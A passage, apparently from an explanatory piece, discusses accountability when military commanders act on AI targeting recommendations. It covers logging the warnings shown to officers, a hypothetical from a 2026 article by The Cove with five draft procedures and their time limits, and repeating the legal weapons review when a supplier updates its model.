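Recording which warnings officers see could lead a force worried about prosecution to show them fewer. An officer who signs to proceed despite a seven-year-old image has produced evidence of recklessness, while one who never saw the date was at most negligent. To keep forces from withholding warnings, the software should display the date of every image and log that it did so. A force could also run a confidential safety investigation separately from the legal one, as some air forces do, so that witnesses can admit mistakes.

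### A recommendation nobody in the unit can audit

The Cove published an article in 2026 about a commander who can't check the software at all. In its hypothetical case, an Australian officer receives a strike recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. An ally built the model, and the ally's analysts studied the target for 16 hours. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The article argues that the Australian commander remains answerable under Australian law, but that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define the standard for such a decision.

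It offers five draft procedures for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on data from an ally or of unknown origin, or that come from a recently updated model.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the unit can show that the target is lawful without relying on the AI.
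- A review after the strike records the model, its score and the checks that people made.

The question about independent evidence is the most useful, because the unit can answer it without understanding the model. If there is no such evidence and the target is a fixed building, the commander should wait, since more checking is almost always feasible. If the target is instead a launcher about to fire, the commander may have to rely on the ally's analysts, and should at least ask what they checked. Reading out "0.94" helps less, because the number means little unless someone has tested whether the model is calibrated for such targets.

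The legal script also fits five questions into 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. That is enough time to learn that nobody knows where the data came from, but not enough to trace it. The flags are similarly limited, because under the draft they change the paperwork and the later review but don't stop the strike.

The article also suggests repeating the legal review of a targeting system when a supplier updates or replaces its model. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, including Australia, must review new weapons, but it is unsettled whether a software update to a decision-support system requires another review. Without one, a commander could rely on a legal approval for a model the force no longer uses.

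These are one writer's proposals, not Australian policy, and nobody has published a test of them. A unit could test the script in an exercise by planting faults in some of the recommendations.
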